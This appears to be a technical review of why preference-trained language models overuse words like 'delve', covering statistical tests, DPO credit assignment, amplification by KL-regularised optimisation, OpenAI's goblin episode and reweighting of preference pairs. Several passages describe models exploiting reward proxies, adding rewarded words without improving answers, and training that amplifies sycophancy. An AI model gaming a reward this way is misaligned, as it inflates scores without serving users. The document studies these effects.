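A preference as slight as the 52.4% in Juzek and Ward's experiment would need about 11,200 discordant pairs to pass the stricter test, more than a quarter of the comparisons in NVIDIA's dataset. In that dataset, a word that occurs independently in 1% of responses would have about 800 discordant pairs, and the response containing it would have to be preferred in 59% of them. Testing a shortlist of only 21 words lowers the required share for 200 pairs from 68% to about 62%, provided that the developer did not choose the words by looking at the same pairs.

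Earlier studies of text datasets ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which, when labels are equally common, depends only on the proportion of a word's occurrences that have a given label. A word that occurs only once therefore gets the highest possible score for its label, so researchers added arbitrary frequency cutoffs. The z-statistic accounts for the number of occurrences, but it favours common words that are only slightly associated with a label. In SNLI, a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the "neither" label. Preference pairs are less prone to this problem, since few of them are discordant on such common words.

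The effects of words that occur together are harder to separate. Suppose raters favour "intricate", which wins 60% of its discordant pairs, and are indifferent to "delve". If 70% of the discordant pairs for "delve" are also discordant for "intricate", with both words in the same response, "delve" wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%. Testing one word at a time can therefore flag both. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a separate coefficient for each word can separate their effects if enough responses contain only one of the two.

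A significant z also doesn't show what caused the imbalance. An even split was a reasonable benchmark in Juzek and Ward's experiment because the paired abstracts were probably similar in quality, but collected data may pair texts of different quality. In the example with biased raters, the word's 122 wins give a z of 3.1 against an even split, but only 1.8 against the 112 wins that quality alone would produce.

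### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues would not make that allowance for quality. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as one word, should give any information about the label, and they argue that all language understanding tasks are competency problems. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. A model that relies on the word alone has learned this correlation without learning how sentences express opinions. On this view, any correlation between a single word and the label is an artefact, and a sound dataset is in marginal balance on every word.

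They also explain why real datasets drift from this standard. Suppose the people who assemble a dataset discard a share r of the negative examples that contain a certain word. Positive examples then make up 1 / (2 − r) of the remaining examples with that word. Discarding one in ten gives 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this percentage, but it makes the imbalance easier for a statistical test or a model to detect.

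Models pick up such signals. Gardner and colleagues gave classifiers single words as input and, for each label, compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI assigned the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. For a model trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. The researchers admit that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the figures may not reflect how the same words affect the models' predictions when they appear in a sentence.

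The statistical test carries over to preference pairs, but the principle needs two changes. First, a word can legitimately decide a particular comparison. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the response with "Canberra" should win. But a word should not help responses win across unrelated prompts regardless of what it contributes. Second, Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is to classify reviews accurately. Relying on such a word is riskier for a reward model, because the language model in training can add a rewarded word without improving anything else.

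Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the definition confuses whether a word predicts a label with whether changing the word would change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the reviewer's opinion. If half of all reviews used negation, "delicious" would predict nothing by itself, yet replacing it with "disgusting" would reverse the meaning of any sentence containing it. Similarly, "intricate" can win 56% of the time without affecting the preference, or 49% of the time while affecting it. Eisenstein concludes that counts cannot identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task.

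*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label does depend on many of the words that researchers call spurious, so a model should neither ignore them nor treat them as uninformative. In preference data, "may" could be such a word. A medical answer often needs it to be accurate, and raters who reward it there are rewarding accuracy, but a model should not learn from them to hedge every sentence.

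### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) extend Gardner and colleagues' argument in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* to the point where it undermines balancing as a remedy. Their first example has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced on single words. A model can still memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" does, and it would then misjudge "not very good". Balancing therefore has to cover pairs of words too, and by the same reasoning longer phrases.

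Balancing can be extended to longer and longer combinations of words, with no natural stopping point. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is equally common with each label, no signal remains for a model to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful point between balancing too little and too much, and whether any procedure could find it.

Both arguments apply to preference pairs. A developer who balances "crucial" may leave "plays a crucial role" unbalanced, although they can add the most common phrases to the list. If every combination of words won exactly half the time, the dataset would contain no preferences, but this problem is much less likely when a developer corrects 20 words out of thousands.

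They also argue that perfect balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. Readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model that has unlearned every such association has no defaults to use when a text is ambiguous. A reward model may likewise use "because" as a hint that a response gives reasons. Removing the hint could make its scores less accurate on responses it cannot judge in any other way.

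Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection to balancing is weaker for overused words. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to use as defaults, and a reward model can also do without a default preference for responses containing "delve". They also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise. Gardner and colleagues found some support for this in a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because it was ambiguous for models. Training on that subset had produced better generalisation, and it contained far fewer single-word signals than a random sample of the same size. But the selection changed more than word counts, so the comparison does not show that balance caused the improvement.

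### Measuring quality without the bias

Conditional balance avoids penalising a word for appearing in better responses, but developers must first know which responses are better. They cannot rely on the raters' choices for this, because the word may have biased those choices. They need a separate measure of quality that is accurate and free of the same bias.

In the 200 pairs with biased raters, the better response wins 85% of the time when it contains the word and 75% when it doesn't. Suppose a quality measure has the same bias as the raters and wrongly scores the response with the word as better in 20 of the 80 pairs where it is worse. By this measure, the better response wins 76% of the time with the word and 75% without it, so the comparison shows almost no bias even though the data are still biased.

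Random errors in the quality measure have the opposite effect. If raters are indifferent to the word but the measure is wrong on 20% of pairs, the response it scores as better wins 71% of the time with the word and 64% without it. A developer would find a bias that does not exist, because the word still carries information about quality that the measure missed.

Asking raters to judge quality separately may not help. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of models' outputs and found that assertiveness distorted how people judged errors as well as their overall preferences. If raters miss mistakes in confident prose, they may also miss them in prose that sounds learned.

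In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated in PRISM, a public dataset. Among responses to the same prompt, features such as length, formatting and refusal language predicted ratings at least as well as text measures designed to capture qualities like factuality and helpfulness. This shows how difficult it is to separate form from substance with automatic measures. It does not prove that people care more about form, because the measures of substance are crude. PRISM's participants also rated specific qualities, but only for the response they had liked most, so a developer could not use those ratings to compare the two responses in a pair.

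Yamamoto and Kawahara used a language model, GPT-5-mini, more narrowly, to judge only whether two answers agreed on the facts, ignoring format, length and level of detail. The results depended heavily on the procedure. Among 26,291 multiple-choice pairs about short stories, the model classified the rejected answer as factually wrong in about 11% when given only the two answers, and in about 33% when the researchers also supplied the story and used a stricter scoring method.

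The stricter method also made scores depend on wording. Its instructions asked whether an answer used the same key terms and phrases as the story, and Yamamoto and Kawahara lowered the score of answers that shared fewer runs of three or more words with the story than the reference answer did. They had a good reason, since the model otherwise gave high scores to generic answers, but a developer studying word choice could not treat such a score as neutral toward wording. Checking factual agreement also requires a reference answer, which an essay or a letter of condolence does not have.

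## How training turns a slight imbalance into a habit

Llama Instruct uses "underscore" 29 times as often as Llama Base, although the best estimate of people's preference for overused words is only two or three percentage points. Training could turn a small preference into such a large increase in two steps. First, the reward model or DPO assigns the word some credit, which may differ from raters' opinion of it. Optimization then turns that credit into a change in how often the model uses the word, and can magnify it many times over.

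### How a word earns credit

Moya and colleagues analyse the first step with a log-linear model. It describes each response by a list of numbers called features, φ, and makes the logarithm of the response's probability a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. One feature might measure accuracy, and another might record whether the response contains "intricate". Causal features determine how good a response is, and the rest are spurious. Only the difference between the two responses in a pair matters:

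Δφ = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected).

If θ is the change in the weights since training began, the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(β θ·Δφ), which is logistic regression on the feature differences Δφ. A linear reward model is the special case in which β is 1 and the weights start at zero, so the analysis covers both DPO and linear reward models.

Two averages over the dataset determine what the model learns:

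μ = average of Δφ

Σ = average of ΔφΔφᵀ.

μ measures how much more of each feature the chosen responses have. For a word in discordant pairs, it is the share of wins minus the share of losses, or s in the formula for the weight on a word in the previous section. For quality it is q. Σ is a matrix containing the average product of every two feature differences. Its entry for quality and the word is k from the same formula.

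Each pair moves the weights in the direction of Δφ, by an amount proportional to β(1 − σ(βθ·Δφ)). The part in brackets is the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response winning. It starts at one half for every pair, so the average initial movement is (β/2)μ. As the model gets better at predicting the labels, the movement slows. While score differences stay small, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, which makes the average movement

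(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ.

Training settles where this is zero:

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

With one measure of quality and one word, both coded as +1 or −1, the word's weight is

θ(word) = (2/β) × (s − kq) / (1 − k²).

Mean bias, the term with s, raises the weight of a word that is more common in chosen responses. Leakage, the term with kq, can lower it. If a word tends to appear in better responses, responses containing it should win more than half the time. If they win only half the time, the model fits the shortfall by giving the word a negative weight.

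In the example of 200 pairs with raters who like "intricate", s is 0.22, k is 0.20 and q is 0.62. With β at 1, the formula gives the word a weight of 0.20, whereas the exact Bradley–Terry calculation gave 0.32. The approximation is too low because the score differences in that example are not small. Moya and colleagues found similar underestimates in simulations with large score differences.

### When mean bias and leakage cancel

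Moya and colleagues prove that if a spurious feature has mean bias or is correlated with quality, training "generically" gives it some weight, meaning that it does so for all combinations of μ and Σ except a set of measure zero. They recognise that the effects of mean bias and correlation could cancel exactly, but treat this as one of the negligible exceptions.

Yet exact cancellation is what happens when raters judge only quality. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights θ†, which are zero for the word. For responses A and B with feature difference d = φ(A) − φ(B), raters choose A with probability σ(θ†·d), or about ½ + θ†·d/4 when differences are small. The average of Δφ for that pair is d times the difference between A's and B's chances of winning, which is d(θ†·d)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

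μ = ½Σθ†.

Σ does not depend on which response wins, because reversing the sign of Δφ leaves ΔφΔφᵀ unchanged. Substituting this μ into the equation for the settled weights gives Σθ = (1/β)Σθ†, so θ = θ†/β and the word's weight is zero. Chosen responses contain the word more often, but leakage cancels the excess exactly. This is why the two terms were equal in the original 200 pairs, where raters were indifferent to the word.

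The cancellation also occurs when the differences are large. Given enough data, logistic regression recovers the true weights if the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model and the regression includes the features that model uses.

Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature would not change people's preferences, so this case fits their assumptions, but they do not discuss it. They use "generically" as if μ and Σ could vary independently, but the raters' behaviour links them. Similarly, a point chosen at random in a square almost never lies on the diagonal, but it always does if its two coordinates must be equal.

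### What breaks the cancellation

The most obvious cause of the imbalance is that raters respond to the word itself. In that case, the word's true weight is not zero, and a model that learns this weight represents the raters correctly. Whether developers should correct the weight depends on whether the raters' preference is genuine.

A reward model that cannot fully detect quality can also give credit to a word that raters are indifferent to. If the model relies on the quality measure from the previous section, which is wrong for one pair in five, the best fit gives "intricate" a credit of about 0.18.

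If quality and the word always change together, the data cannot separate their effects. Moya and colleagues included such a case in a small test of reward learning, where one spurious feature changed only when a causal feature did. If both weights start at zero, training moves them by the same amount at every step, so the spurious feature gets half the credit.

Stopping training early can also leave the word with some credit. The first update is proportional to μ, so in the original 200 pairs it raises the word's weight by 0.12 for every 0.60 it adds to the weight on quality. Leakage reduces the word's weight only after quality has gained some weight. In the small-difference approximation, the word's credit peaks at about 0.09, when quality has reached 63% of its final weight, and then falls towards zero. Reward models commonly train for a single pass through the data, so they may stop before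 this correction is complete.

Moya and colleagues observed a similar path in a simulation. They generated 10,000 pairs in which simulated raters judged only by causal features, which were correlated with spurious ones. Over 15,000 training steps, the weights on the spurious features overshot the predicted level, then drifted down but still ended above it. The researchers attribute this to score differences that were too large for their approximation. But the exact optimum for such labels gives the spurious features no weight, apart from sampling error, so the weights may still have been falling when training ended.

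### Why more data from the same source does not help

Collecting more pairs in the same way measures a word's credit more precisely but doesn't reduce it. For the raters who like "intricate", the credit of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.18 with 200 pairs, so it could be mostly noise. With 20,000 pairs the standard error is 0.018, and the credit is still about 0.32.

Moya and colleagues divide the error on new data into two parts. Estimation error comes from a limited sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. Shift error arises when the relationship between spurious features and quality differs from that in the training data, and it would remain even with unlimited data. If the relationship stays the same, relying on a spurious feature does no harm by this measure. But training a language model can change the relationship, because the model can add a rewarded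 word to a weak answer. Reducing shift error requires a different kind of data, such as pairs of equally good responses that differ only in wording.

They tested these predictions on three kinds of model. Each experiment broke the cancellation in a different way, which limits what we can conclude about words from the results.

The linear models had five causal and five spurious features, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two groups. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on similar pairs rose slightly. On pairs where the researchers had reversed the spurious features, accuracy levelled off just below chance. The labels depended only on the causal features, so the weights on the spurious features should have vanished as the data grew. They did not, possibly in part because the researchers capped the overall size of the weights. A model that cannot give the causal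 features their full weight can fit the labels better by putting some weight on the spurious features correlated with them.

The neural networks received a scrambled mixture of features. The causal features were noisy, while one spurious feature tracked quality almost perfectly, so the networks could predict the labels better from it than from the causal features. Accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. When the researchers reversed the correlation, accuracy was about 25% and did not improve as the training set grew.

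For the language model experiment, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 comparisons between invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities decided which hotel was better. Better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff, but these features did not affect which hotel was judged better.

| Relationship between irrelevant details and quality | Accuracy |
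|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% |
| None | 74.00% |
| Reversed | 64.20% |

The training labels always favoured the better hotel. With no label errors, a larger score gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps rewarding any feature that widens the gap. The irrelevant details also had a correlation strength of 0.99, far above the 0.20 between "intricate" and quality in the 200 pairs. The experiment shows that DPO can make a language model rely on irrelevant details in its judgements. But the model only had to choose between descriptions in the prompt, so the experiment does not test whether it would develop a habit in its own writing.

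### How optimization magnifies the credit

The second step follows from the exact solution to the training objective, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as exponentially tilting the starting model by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that statistical physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s.

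Take two responses that differ in reward only because one contains a certain word. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the response with the word. If they choose it with probability p, training multiplies the model's odds of producing that response rather than the other by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

As a stylised example, a 52.4% preference corresponds to odds of 1.10 and a reward gap of about 0.096. With β at 1, training multiplies the model's odds by the same 1.10. With β at 0.1, the value used in the hotel experiment, it multiplies them by 1.10 to the tenth power, or about 2.6. With β at 0.02, the exponent is 50 and the multiplier is about 120.

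The same calculation also magnifies uncertainty. The recomputed confidence interval for Juzek and Ward's experiment ran from roughly 49% to 55%, which covers everything from a decline to an enormous increase:

| β | Multiplier at 49% | Multiplier at 52.4% | Multiplier at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 120 | 23,000 |

If 1% of responses contained the word before training, a multiplier of 2.6 would raise that to 2.6%, and a multiplier of 120 would raise it to about 55%.

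The same calculation can estimate the preference needed to produce an observed increase. For rare words, odds and frequency change by nearly the same factor, so the 29-fold increase in "underscore" would require a preference of about 58% with β at 0.1, or 51.7% with β at 0.02. These figures assume that preference training caused the whole increase, although Llama Instruct's fine-tuning could have contributed.

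The 52.4% figure also came from abstracts that differed in many words. If ten words shared the reward gap equally, each would have a gap of less than 0.01, and its odds would rise by only about 10% with β at 0.1. The tilt can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, but at that setting the measured preference would be too small to explain the largest increases in single words.

Training may make some words more common even if the words themselves don't raise the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies why models agree with users' false beliefs, but its central result applies to any trait of a response. At the optimum, a trait becomes more common exactly when responses with it have a higher average value of e^(r/β) under the starting model than responses without it, whether or not the trait itself earned the reward.

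Suppose half of a model's answers are careful, and "intricate" appears in 12% of the careful answers and 8% of the careless ones, or 10% overall. If the reward model gives credit only for care, strong optimization leaves almost nothing but careful answers, so the word's share rises to about 12% and no further. If the reward model also gives the word itself a credit of 0.096, and β is 0.1, the share reaches about 26%. A share far above the word's frequency in good answers therefore suggests that the reward model gives credit for the word itself, or for something closely tied to it.

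Shapira and colleagues also show that the change in a trait's share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. Preference training therefore cannot promote a word that the starting model never uses. With strong optimization, rare responses with very high rewards can dominate the average and reverse the direction of the change.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it preference collapse when training almost eliminates a minority preference. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. If training maximized the reward with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model would always give the first answer. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the optimization, not the ratings, causes the loss of variety.

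The usual KL penalty prevents that outcome but makes the result depend on the starting model. When β is 1, the trained model matches the raters' split only if the two answers were equally likely under the starting model. If the starting model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and raters are evenly divided, the trained model still does.

Xiao and colleagues found such lopsided starting points in practice. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, the starting model often gave one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more moderate. The researchers suggest that differences in length may be responsible, because each extra token generally lowers an answer's probability.

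The same mechanism can preserve a verbal habit that arose during fine-tuning. If raters are indifferent to a word, even perfectly balanced preference data will not train the model to use it less. Removing the habit would require data that penalise the word, which would misrepresent those raters' preferences.

Stopping training early reduces the effect but does not eliminate it, since the model is still moving towards a biased target. Xiao and colleagues instead changed the penalty so that the best possible model would match the reward model's preferences. With β at 1, their measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These figures concern preferences between whole responses, not particular words, but they show that developers can reduce amplification without changing the preference data.

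### Does real training reach the optimum?

The formula for the tilt describes a target that actual training may not reach. Shapira and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning methods approximate the optimum only when the model is sufficiently flexible and training runs nearly to completion. Stopping sooner would usually produce a smaller increase than the one in the table.

Training can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines tasks in which every output is either valid or invalid. The ideal model would spread its probability over many valid outputs, but a real model may be unable to represent that spread. When β is small, training then tends to favour a model that repeats a few valid outputs, because a language model can easily learn to assign high probability to one fixed sequence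 of tokens. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. If it carries over to ordinary writing, a model could repeat a rewarded phrase more often than the phrase's reward alone would justify.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted features in the training data of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to test their effect. They compared DPO, a related preference method called KTO, and fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In one version, correct answers to mathematics problems contained "the", "number" or "in", while rejected answers did not. The researchers applied such patterns to either 10% or 90% of the training pairs.

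| Planted pattern | Training method | Accuracy at 10% | Accuracy at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, mathematics | DPO | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Words, questions about documents | DPO | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| Dates, questions about documents | DPO | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| "No answer" as the chosen response | DPO | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| "No answer" as the chosen response | Fine-tuning | 46.5% | 10.8% |

Planted words barely affected accuracy, including under fine-tuning and KTO. The large drop in accuracy came when the chosen response to a question about a document was "no answer". Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the chosen responses, so the model learned to respond "no answer". DPO was much less affected. This agrees with evidence from OLMo that fine-tuning can introduce a verbal habit before preference training begins.

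DPO may appear resistant partly because Shuieh and colleagues used a single pass through the data with a low learning rate, which may have changed the models very little. After DPO, the models' accuracy on questions about documents stayed between 30.1% and 31.1% in every condition except the "no answer" one. Comparing them with the untrained models would help to show how much they changed.

More importantly for lexical overuse, Shuieh and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct, not how often they contained the planted words. A model can solve every problem correctly and still write "number" in each solution. The experiment that planted "Yes, you are right." did count how often the model wrote the phrase, but the model had already seen it during fine-tuning, so the result does not show how much of the habit came from preference training.

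## Removing or weighting pairs by the words they contain

Deleting the examples that contain a word is the most drastic way to keep training from magnifying a preference for it. OpenAI did this in 2026, after its models had begun to mention goblins often. Milder methods keep some or all of the examples and change how much they count for or against the word.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

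This did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when the increase was larger and clearly concentrated in one personality. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one of them, "Nerdy", included an instruction to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

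OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, much as in a discordant pair. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it favoured the outputs with creature words.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread such a verbal tic. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which makes the tic even more likely. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality,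 but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI identified a reward for a personality as the source. It does not say that human ratings shaped this reward, so the case is not evidence that raters prefer responses that mention goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

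The filter's own effect is unknown because OpenAI made several changes together. OpenAI attributes the drop in creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking to retiring the Nerdy personality, a change that did not involve retraining on filtered data. It gives no figures for a model trained after all the changes, and even such figures would combine the effects of filtering the data and removing the reward.

### What a word filter removes

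When OpenAI looked for related tics, it added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that only matches words would delete an explanation of amphibians along with a stray metaphor. The Codex instruction makes an exception for relevant uses, which a word list cannot do. A developer could keep examples whose prompt mentions the animal, but the filter would still delete a good answer that mentions frogs in response to a question about pond life.

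With preference data, the result also depends on which pairs the filter drops. In the earlier example, raters were indifferent to "intricate", which won 112 of its 200 discordant pairs and lost 88. Dropping all 200 removes the direct evidence about the word, so a reward model has little reason to reward or penalise it, except by analogy with similar words. Dropping only the pairs whose chosen response contains the word removes the 112 wins and keeps the 88 losses. This creates a strong bias against "intricate", because the word loses every remaining discordant pair and the reward model can keep lowering its training loss by increasing the penalty.

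Like balanced data, a filter that treats both responses in a pair alike leaves in place any habit the model learned in fine-tuning. It can also delete a lot of data. Suppose a developer lists 20 words, each of which occurs independently in 1% of responses. The chance that neither response in a pair contains any of them is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the filter would drop about a third of the pairs. In NVIDIA's dataset, that would be about 13,400 of the 40,476 comparisons.

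### Downsampling and weighting

Downsampling removes pairs only from the side that has too many. Suppose annotators preferred the response containing a certain word in 90 of 100 discordant pairs, and the developer wants an even split. Downsampling keeps the 10 pairs in which they rejected that response and a random 10 of the 90 in which they preferred it. It discards the other 80 pairs, along with any information they held about accuracy or clarity.

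Weighting can reach the same balance with all 100 pairs. Inverse-frequency weights make each pair count less the more common its outcome is:

weight of a win = 100 / (2 × 90) ≈ 0.56

weight of a loss = 100 / (2 × 10) = 5.

The wins and the losses now have a total weight of 50 each. But the ten losses carry half the weight, so the weighted data are less informative than 100 equally weighted pairs. The effective sample size measures this loss:

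effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²) ≈ 36.

If all pairs are equally noisy, a weighted average over these 100 pairs is about as precise as an ordinary average over 36. It is still more precise than an average over the 20 pairs left by downsampling, because it uses all 90 wins.

If the response containing a word is preferred in a share p ≥ 1/2 of the word's discordant pairs, downsampling to an even split keeps a fraction 2(1 − p) of those pairs. Weighting them to an even split instead gives an effective sample size of 4p(1 − p) times the original number of pairs.

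| Share of discordant pairs the word wins | Pairs left per 1,000 after downsampling | Effective sample size per 1,000 with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 952 | 998 |
| 56% | 880 | 986 |
| 60% | 800 | 960 |
| 75% | 500 | 750 |
| 90% | 200 | 360 |
| 99% | 20 | 40 |

When a preference is as slight as the 52.4% in Juzek and Ward's experiment, weighting barely reduces the effective sample size. The loss becomes serious only when annotators nearly always prefer the response containing a given word.

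Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. In the 90–10 example, each loss counts nine times as much as each win, so a single mislabelled loss would account for 5% of the total weight. A developer can limit the damage by capping the weights. A cap of 3 would raise the effective sample size from 36 to 54, but the response containing the word would still win 62.5% of the weighted pairs.

The effective sample size does not show whether the pairs that lose weight were more useful than the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 3 models, found that DPO works best when the chosen response is much better than the rejected one. When nearly all the responses came from strong models, DPO on an AI judge's choices gave an average benchmark score of 55.4. The score rose to 57.4 when the researchers included weaker models and used the worst response as the rejected one. If strong models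 also use "intricate" more often, many of the pairs in which the response containing the word was chosen will have this large gap in quality, and the model could learn less about quality if those pairs are given less weight.

However, a smaller dataset is not always worse. In the same project, scores on two benchmarks stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

### Balancing many words at once

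A developer with a list of words might compute weights for each one and multiply them, but this goes wrong when the words occur together. Suppose "intricate" and "delve" always appear in the same responses, and those responses win 90 of 100 discordant pairs. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives each win a weight of 0.31 and each loss a weight of 25. Wins would then make up only 10% of the total weight, reversing the imbalance.

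The weights therefore have to satisfy all the conditions jointly. For pair j and word k, let Δ_jk be +1 if only the chosen response contains the word, −1 if only the rejected response does, and 0 otherwise. Let ρ_j be the pair's share of the total weight. Word k is balanced when

Σ_j ρ_j Δ_jk = 0.

Many sets of weights may meet these conditions. A reasonable choice is the set closest to uniform, since it changes the raters' evidence as little as possible. If KL divergence measures the distance, the problem with n pairs is to

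minimise Σ_j ρ_j log(n ρ_j),

subject to one balance condition for each word and a total weight of 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number λ_k to each word's condition and a number μ to the total. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each ρ_j is zero:

log(n ρ_j) + 1 + λ·Δ_j + μ = 0,

where λ·Δ_j is the sum of λ_k Δ_jk over all the words. Solving for ρ_j gives

ρ_j ∝ exp(−λ·Δ_j).

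Each listed word k that appears only in the chosen response multiplies the pair's weight by e^(−λ_k), and each one that appears only in the rejected response multiplies it by e^(λ_k). A developer can find the λ values by minimising log Σ_j exp(−λ·Δ_j), where exp(−λ·Δ_j) is the weight of pair j. This function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and its gradient is zero exactly when every word is balanced. The developer needs to find only one number per word, however many pairs the dataset has.

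If only one word is being balanced, and the response containing it wins 90 of the 100 pairs that differ on it, balance requires 90e^(−λ) = 10e^λ, so e^λ is 3. Each win gets a weight of 1/3 and each loss a weight of 3, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Pairs that do not differ on the word keep a weight of 1. The total weight of the 100 discordant pairs falls from 100 to 60, though a developer can add a condition that preserves the original total. When "intricate" and "delve" always occur together, only the sum of their λ values affects the weights, so their shared bias is not corrected twice.

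Developers can also adjust the weights to correct for one word at a time, going through the list repeatedly until the weights stop changing. Survey statisticians use this technique, called raking, to make a sample match known facts about a population.

When the imbalances are mild, weighting reduces the effective sample size only slightly. Suppose that, for each of the 20 words from the filtering example, annotators prefer the response containing the word in 56% of its discordant pairs. Weighting would leave an effective sample size of about 99.4% of the dataset, whereas the filter would drop a third of it.

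Rare words can look imbalanced by chance. If a word is equally likely to appear in the chosen or the rejected response, ten discordant pairs will still split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Weighting would correct for this chance imbalance, so it makes sense to balance only words whose imbalance is statistically significant.

#### When the conditions conflict

Some sets of conditions cannot all hold unless certain pairs get no weight. The obvious case is a word that never loses. But conflicts can also arise between words that both win and lose, as in this example with 100 pairs:

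| Chosen response contains | Rejected response contains | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "intricate" | neither word | 40 |
| "intricate" | "delve" | 30 |
| "delve" | "intricate" | 30 |

"Delve" is already balanced, at 30 wins and 30 losses, while "intricate" has 70 wins and 30 losses. Giving less weight to the 30 pairs in which "intricate" beats "delve" would unbalance "delve". The only remaining option is to give less weight to the 40 pairs in the top row, and full balance requires giving them no weight.

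In general, a conflict exists if you can assign points to the words, positive or negative, so that the chosen response has at least as many points as the rejected one in every pair and more in at least one. Here, assigning one point to each word meets this condition.

In such a case, the λ values grow without limit and the weights of the problem pairs shrink towards zero. A developer who checks only whether the words are balanced might not notice that the procedure has in effect deleted 40% of the pairs. Partial balance preserves much more of these pairs' weight. Lowering the share of wins for "intricate" from 70% to 55% leaves each of the 40 pairs with one sixth of the weight of each other pair, whereas lowering it to 51% leaves each with only 3%.

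One compromise is to penalise any remaining imbalance instead of forbidding it. The developer minimises

Σ_j ρ_j log(n ρ_j) + (c/2) Σ_k (Σ_j ρ_j Δ_jk)²,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The weights have the same exponential form, but λ_k now equals c times the imbalance that remains for word k, so it stays finite. A developer can raise c gradually and stop when the effective sample size falls too far. Better balance than that requires new pairs, such as ones in which a response with neither word beats one with "intricate".

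### Where to set the target share

A better target than an even split is the share of pairs that responses containing the word would win if raters ignored the word and judged everything else. In the 200 pairs for "intricate", that share is 56%. An even split is easy to aim for, but it over-corrects when a word appears more often in better responses.

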